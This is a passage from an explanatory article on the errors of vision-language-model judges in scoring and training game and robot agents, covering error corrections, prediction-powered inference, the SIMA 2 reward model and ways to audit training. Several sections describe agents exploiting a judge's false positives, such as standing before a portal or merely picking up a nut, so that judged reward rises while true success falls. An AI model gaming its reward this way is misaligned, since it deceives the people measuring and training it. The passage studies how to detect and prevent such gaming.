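Fang and colleagues compared their scores with human preferences for 147 pairs of results. The yes-or-no criteria matched the majority choice in 73% of pairs, and the VLM's general ratings of visual quality matched in 80%. An equal mix of the two matched in 83% of all pairs, but in only 69% of those with similar scores. These results don't show how much the separate inspection contributed, and people choosing the better sofa may not care about a detail as small as 48 millimeters of wood. Models also make the final decision on both kinds of criteria, so the inspection isn't a fixed program. The researchers plan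 to add fixed scripts for measurements.

Minecraft's cave task could work in a similar way:

| Criterion | Evidence | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| The agent placed at least eight of its ten torches | Blocks in the game state | Code |
| The torches aren't all in one clump | Distances between the torches | Code |
| The agent didn't break the flower pots | Game state before and after | Code |
| The decorations look good together | A slow camera tour of the finished cave | A VLM, tested against several people |
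| The agent tried something inventive | The tour and frames from the whole run | A VLM, with people checking unusual cases |

Researchers should decide in advance which evidence counts when the VLM and the game state disagree. If the VLM counts only four torches and the game state contains ten, the count should be ten, because the others may be around a corner. But the higher count shouldn't raise the score for appearance. If a visitor would see only four torches, a lower score for decoration may be fair.

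## How do judge errors affect rankings and training?

A judge's sensitivity and specificity determine how far its errors shift an agent's measured success rate. Sensitivity is the share of truly successful runs that the judge accepts, and specificity is the share of failed runs that it rejects. A judge with agreement bias has high sensitivity but much lower specificity.

Suppose an agent truly succeeds in a share θ of its runs. The judge accepts some of those successes, and it also accepts some of the failures, so the success rate it reports is

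observed = θ × sensitivity + (1 − θ) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for θ gives the corrected rate:

θ = (observed + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends it when a language model is the judge. The denominator, known as Youden's J, is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a judge that accepts failures as often as successes, like the model that accepted every run in the MiniGrid test. When it is 0, no formula can recover the true success rate from the verdicts.

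A judge with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7 gives a 30% success rate to an agent that always fails and 90% to one that always succeeds. It overstates true success rates below 75% and understates those above. Agents in open-ended games mostly fail, so their raw scores will usually be too high. If the judge's sensitivity and specificity are the same for every agent, the ranking should stay the same, although a true gap of 10 points shrinks to 6.

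### A reversed ranking

Judge errors can change the ranking when one agent fools the judge more easily than another. For example, if agent A is better than agent B but B fools the judge more easily, the judge could rank B above A.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| True success rate | 30% | 25% |
| Sensitivity | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Specificity | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| Successes accepted, as a share of all runs | 27% | 22.5% |
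| Failures accepted, as a share of all runs | 14% | 22.5% |
| Success rate the judge reports | 41% | 45% |

Applying the correction to each agent with its own specificity recovers the true rates:

A: (0.41 + 0.8 − 1) / (0.9 + 0.8 − 1) = 0.21 / 0.7 = 0.30

B: (0.45 + 0.7 − 1) / (0.9 + 0.7 − 1) = 0.15 / 0.6 = 0.25

A researcher might instead pool the human-labeled videos of both agents and estimate a single specificity of about 0.75. The corrected rates would then be about 25% for A and 31% for B. The order would still be wrong, and B's lead would grow from four points to six, because the pooled correction subtracts the same amount from both agents' rates and then divides by 0.65.

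Specificity could easily differ like this in a game. When A fails to get a sheep into a pen, it may have wandered off into the woods. B may have led the sheep to the pen but shut the gate just too early, which looks much more like success. Judges also had more trouble recognizing the failures of stronger agents on web tasks.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports a case in which a judge reversed the ranking of two models on a text task. Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5 answered biology exam questions, and a third language model judged the answers. Gemma 3 was 4.8 percentage points more accurate, but the judge's verdicts put it 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models' scores with one shared calibration, a single set of judge error rates estimated from human-labeled examples, put Gemma 3 33 points behind. The 95% confidence interval ran from 19 to 49 points behind,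 which wrongly ruled out a lead for Gemma 3.

The judge's J was 0.09 on Gemma 3's answers and 0.38 on Qwen 2.5's, a warning that it could hardly tell Gemma 3's right answers from its wrong ones. The warning signs were weaker on math questions, where the two values of J were 0.40 and 0.52 and the difference could have been chance. The models were almost tied on these questions, but the shared correction still put Gemma 3 about nine points behind, with an interval that excluded a tie.

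### Correcting a large sample with a small one

A judge can score 10,000 videos, while people may have time for only 200. Prediction-powered inference (PPI) combines the two. People label a random sample of the videos, and the researcher uses the judge's average error on that sample to adjust its average on all of them:

estimate = judge's average on all videos + (people's average − judge's average on the labeled videos)

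Suppose the judge accepts 41% of A's 10,000 videos. On the 200 labeled videos, people accept 31% and the judge accepts 43%. PPI then estimates that people would accept 41 + (31 − 43) = 29% of all 10,000 videos. The method also works for graded scores, such as AutoEval's scale from 0 to 1. For cave decoration, PPI would estimate what a group of raters would have said, on average, about all the videos.

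A refinement called PPI++ adjusts how much weight the judge gets:

estimate = people's average + λ × (judge's average on all videos − judge's average on the labeled videos)

Setting λ to 1 gives ordinary PPI, and setting it to 0 leaves out the judge's scores. The value that minimizes random error is about 0.6 for agent A and about 0.45 for agent B, whose videos the judge scores less accurately. With the numbers above, the estimate for A becomes 31 + 0.6 × (41 − 43) = 29.8%.

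The table shows how precisely each method would measure the difference between A and B, given 200 randomly chosen human labels per agent and unlimited judged videos. The margins come from standard variance formulas.

| Method | 95% margin on the difference |
|---|---|
| Human labels alone | ±8.7 points |
| Correction from sensitivity and specificity | ±12.3 points |
| PPI | ±8.4 points |
| PPI++ | ±7.0 points |

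None of these can establish a true difference of five points. Reducing the margin to five points would take about 400 labels per agent with PPI++ and about 610 without the judge. A mediocre judge therefore saves roughly a third of the labeling, which is useful but much less than one might expect from the ratio of 10,000 to 200.

The correction from sensitivity and specificity does worse than ignoring the judge because dividing by J also magnifies the random error in the estimates. Lee and colleagues derive a condition for when this method beats human labels alone. It implies that a judge with equal sensitivity and specificity must reach about 0.85 on both, even in the best case, when the agent succeeds half the time. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena, a collection of human votes on pairs of chatbot answers, met the condition. One did on AlpacaEval, which they suggest is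 easier to judge.

The older correction, which uses the judge's sensitivity and specificity, has an advantage over PPI when the labeled videos come from outside the main evaluation. Suppose they come from easy worlds, where A succeeds 60% of the time and the judge reports 62%. PPI would subtract only two points and put A's rate in the main evaluation at 39%. The older correction would still give 30%, provided the judge's error rates are the same in easy and hard worlds. Labeling a random sample of videos from the main evaluation makes that assumption unnecessary.

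Neither method corrects reliably for a very poor judge. In Fiedler's biology example, the older correction with separate calibrations gave an interval from 64 points behind to 53 points ahead. PPI++ got the direction right but estimated the lead at 14.9 points instead of 4.8, and its interval excluded the true value.

### Reporting the uncertainty

Most confidence intervals for judged scores reflect only the number of videos. In simulations by Lee and colleagues with 1,000 test cases, intervals around the raw score almost never contained the true rate. Judging more videos makes this worse, because the interval narrows around the wrong number. An accurate interval also has to include uncertainty in the judge's error rates. In the same simulations, intervals that did so contained the true rate about 95% of the time.

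Fiedler calculates such intervals with the bootstrap, which means drawing random samples from the labeled and the judged data many times, with replacement, and repeating the whole calculation each time. If two agents play in the same worlds, the samples should consist of worlds, so that both agents' runs in a world stay together. Fiedler also recommends reporting:

- whether the scores are raw or corrected, and by which method
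- how many labels the correction uses, and whether the agents share them
- the judge's sensitivity and specificity on each agent's output, with intervals
- how much J differs between the agents

The third item would be difficult for existing game benchmarks. PlaySuite's human study has 60 recordings of 14 agents, or about four per agent, which is far too few to estimate the judge's specificity on each agent's videos. Researchers with this little data can still calculate how large a difference in specificity would overturn their ranking, and readers can then decide whether a difference that large seems likely. In the example above, B's four-point lead disappears if the judge's specificity is between five and six points lower on B's videos than on A's.

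### Keeping the judge fixed

Estimates of sensitivity and specificity apply only to the exact model and prompt that produced them. In the MiniGrid tests, changing the prompt alone made the same judge much stricter or more lenient. If researchers reword the prompt after looking at the results, the old error rates no longer apply, and they may also end up choosing the wording that favors their own agent. The error rates can also stop applying if a company updates the model behind a judge.

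*FrontierVideo* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents that produce videos, fixes the scoring plan for each task before evaluating any agent. Its designers also test their checks on blank videos, frozen videos and videos with deliberate faults, as well as on valid alternatives that should still receive credit. A game benchmark could run similar tests with a black screen, a single repeated frame and an agent that stands still. If it also keeps the recordings, a new judge can rescore every agent.

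The videos used to write the prompt should be separate from those used to estimate the judge's errors. A prompt tuned on 50 videos will usually perform better on those 50 than on new ones, since some changes fix quirks of individual recordings. Researchers can tune the prompt on one set for as long as they like, then freeze it and measure sensitivity and specificity once on a held-out set.

A judge and an agent from the same model family may have the same blind spots. An agent that mistakes a wooden pickaxe for a stone one might stop early, and a judge built on the same model might make the same mistake. A judge's preference for a familiar writing style can matter when it evaluates text, but this seems less of a concern when it evaluates a gameplay video that contains little of the agent's writing.

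A judge can also be biased against a model from its own family. Fiedler's second judge was Gemma 4, a newer model in Gemma 3's family. On the biology questions, it placed Gemma 3 behind Qwen 2.5 by 11.5 points, although Gemma 3 was actually ahead. Human labels for each agent reveal errors in either direction, whatever their cause. A second judge from another family is cheaper, but it may share the first judge's mistakes that are unrelated to family, such as missing something too small to make out.

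### SIMA 2's reward model

When an agent trains on a judge's scores, the judge's errors affect what the agent learns as well as its reported success rate. SIMA 2 uses three Gemini models: one proposes tasks, one is the agent, and one scores videos of the agent's attempts from 0 to 100. The rubric covers whether the agent completed the task and avoided unnecessary actions, and a score of 50 or more counts as a success. The agent then trains on its own scored attempts.

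To calibrate the rubric, the SIMA Team adjusted the prompt until the scores matched human preferences between pairs of attempts in a small dataset. The paper doesn't report how well the finished rubric matched people on other videos. Preferences between pairs are also little help in choosing the threshold. If every score went up by 20 points, the attempts would rank in the same order, but many more would pass the threshold of 50.

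The team tried this in ASKA, a Viking survival game that the agent had not trained on. At first, the agent scored above 50 on less than a quarter of a fixed set of tasks, such as gathering berries or putting out a campfire. After several rounds of training, it scored above 50 on all of them and averaged higher than experienced human players.

The same Gemini reward model that supplied the training signal also produced these scores. They show that training raised the judged score, but not how much the agent's play improved. The comparison with people is also less impressive than it sounds, because the rubric penalizes unnecessary actions. A person who stops to look around on the way to the campfire could lose points even after putting it out.

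A second test in ASKA gives more independent evidence. After the agent practiced tasks that the task-setting model proposed, the team instructed it by hand to work through the early part of the game's technology tree. It got much further than the original SIMA 2 and built a shelter within an hour, a visible result that doesn't depend on the reward model's score. However, this is closer to a demonstration than a measured success rate.

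The agent trained on city scenes generated by Genie 3, a Google DeepMind model that creates interactive worlds. Its scores rose on nearly all of the training tasks, often by 25 points or more, and on most of the test tasks, which were set in natural landscapes. The improvement in new worlds makes it less likely that the agent had only memorized the training scenes. The agent may still have learned behavior that the reward model overrates in every world, since the reported scores appear to come from that same model.

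For ASKA, the team had already written tests that read the game's screen and used them to compare SIMA 2 with its predecessor. Running the same tests before and after self-improvement would have been a better way to measure the agent's gains than relying on Gemini's scores.

### Why training finds the judge's mistakes

Errors are especially common among the runs that a judge accepts from a weak agent. If the agent succeeds 5% of the time, and the judge has a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.8, then the share of accepted runs that are real successes is

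(0.05 × 0.9) / (0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.2) ≈ 0.19

Four out of five examples that the weak agent learns from would be failures, compared with about a third at a true success rate of 30%. Raising the judge's specificity to 0.99 would reduce the weak agent's share of failures to about one in six. Raising the judge's sensitivity to 1 without changing its specificity would hardly help.

Training also multiplies the judge's mistakes, because it makes rewarded behavior more common. Suppose agent A has to enter a portal. When it tries, it succeeds 30% of the time and the judge accepts 41% of its runs, as in the earlier example. When it stands in front of the portal, it never succeeds, but the judge accepts 60% of the videos. Training on the judge's verdicts therefore favors standing still. The judged success rate rises from 41% to 60% while the true rate falls from 30% to zero.

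The judge's specificity on the agent's new behavior is only 0.4, down from 0.8 in the earlier calibration. The old value would give a corrected rate of (0.60 + 0.8 − 1) / 0.7 ≈ 57%, as if the agent had nearly doubled its success rate. Calibration goes out of date as the agent learns, so researchers need fresh labels from the current agent.

False negatives mostly slow learning, because the agent gets no reward for some of its successes. They do more harm when they always affect the same method. If the judge never counts wool made from string as a success, the agent may stop making it that way.

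### Experiments with false rewards

The best experiments come mostly from robotics, where researchers can check the true result in a simulator or on a real tabletop. Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues (2026), in *From Demonstrations to Rewards*, trained a simulated robot arm to fit a nut onto a peg, with a Qwen VLM's verdicts as the only reward. The judged reward rose during training, but the robot never completed the task. The judge often reported success too early, for example when the robot had only picked up the nut.

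Some agents have learned well from imperfect judges. In *Vision-Language Models as a Source of Rewards* (2023), agents trained only on a VLM's reward also earned more of the true reward. The researchers saw no reward hacking, in which the judged reward keeps rising while the true reward falls, but they limit this finding to their training budget. Longer training might have uncovered an exploit. Reward hacking probably also depends on whether the judge wrongly accepts something the agent can easily do, such as picking up a nut.

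*The Dark Side of Rich Rewards* (2024) tested how false positives affect agents learning to play the game Montezuma's Revenge. To control the errors, the researchers used a simulated reward model that read the game's internal state, then allowed some false positives. These slowed learning significantly, and the agents did worse than agents that received no such reward. The researchers treat having no such reward as the extreme case of false negatives.

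A judge's accuracy on recorded videos seems to help predict how well it will work in training. In *RoboReward*, Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) trained simulated robots with reward models of varying accuracy and found a correlation of 0.83 between accuracy and the robots' final performance. Robots also learned faster with reward models that scored progress on five levels than with yes-or-no models, and the five-level models worked nearly as well as the simulator's own reward. This is encouraging for graded game judges, but the researchers trained these models on correct labels from the same tasks. A general-purpose model may give partial credit much less reliably.

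### Making the judge harder to fool

Researchers can reduce false positives by making the judge stricter. *VLAW* (Guo, Lee et al., 2026) compared a VLM's yes-or-no answers with hand labels for 40 robot videos. The VLM accepted 15 of the 22 successes and 8 of the 18 failures, so about a third of the videos it accepted were failures. The team then accepted a video only if the model gave "yes" a probability above 0.8, which substantially reduced the false positives.

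They used this stricter judge to select AI-generated videos for training. After two rounds, the robot succeeded in 86.8% of real attempts on average, compared with 75.2% when trained only on successful real attempts. These real attempts test the robot's performance outside the generated videos. A judge that makes errors can evidently still be useful for choosing examples, at least when the training data also includes real successes.

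A stricter threshold can leave an agent with fewer successes to learn from. If SIMA 2 had required a score of 80 instead of 50, it might have had very few in the first round, when most tasks scored below 50.

Gumbsch and colleagues make the prompt itself stricter. They take three successful demonstrations and cut each one off at every possible point, so that most of the clips show an unfinished task. A second VLM rewrites the task description up to 100 times, and the system keeps a new version only if it improves

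share of unfinished clips rejected + 0.01 × share of finished clips accepted

On a task where the robot moves a can, the final prompt reduced false positives from 26.1% to 0%, but the share of successes it accepted fell from 100% to 68.8%. This happened because the measure used to choose prompts gives accepted successes a weight of only 0.01. A judge that rejects everything would score 1.00, almost as much as the 1.01 for a perfect judge, so the researchers run the search several times from different starting points to avoid getting stuck on such a judge.

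These percentages come from the same clips that guided the search, so error rates on new videos may be higher. The better evidence is that robots trained with the fixed final prompt had higher true success rates in simulation. A real robot trained with that prompt to put a lid on a pot did about as well as with a hand-written success check. The clips also show only successes that stop early, with no real failures. For a game, it would make sense to add videos of agents doing the wrong thing, since an exploring agent will produce these.

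*RoboReward* creates some of its failed examples by keeping a successful video and changing the instruction. A video of a robot picking up a cup becomes a failed example if the new instruction is to pick up a spoon. This method resembles the proposed test of scoring a ladder recording with the rubric for a clock, and it could supply thousands of failed examples from existing Minecraft videos. People would still have to confirm, by watching the video or checking the game state, that the agent hadn't completed both tasks.

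### Auditing an agent while it trains

The judge that supplies the training reward shouldn't be the only measure of whether training worked. A second judge, with a different model and prompt, can score a sample of the runs without affecting the reward. If the training judge's scores keep rising while the second judge's stay flat, the agent may have learned to exploit the training judge's errors. The second judge becomes a less reliable check if researchers use it to choose which version of the agent to keep, because they are then selecting for its errors too.

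Human audits are most efficient when they focus on runs the judge accepted. If a trick accounts for 5% of those runs, a random sample of 60 has about a 95% chance of including at least one example. The sample also gives a lower limit on the true success rate. If the judge accepts 41% of all runs and people confirm two-thirds of those, the true success rate is at least 27%, since the judge may also have rejected some successful runs.

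In Minecraft, researchers could use a game-state check only for auditing. The reward would still come from the video, but code could record after every round whether the agent had really made the ladder. Researchers could then directly measure how specificity changes as an agent trains on a judge's scores, and learn how often they need new human labels in games without such a check.
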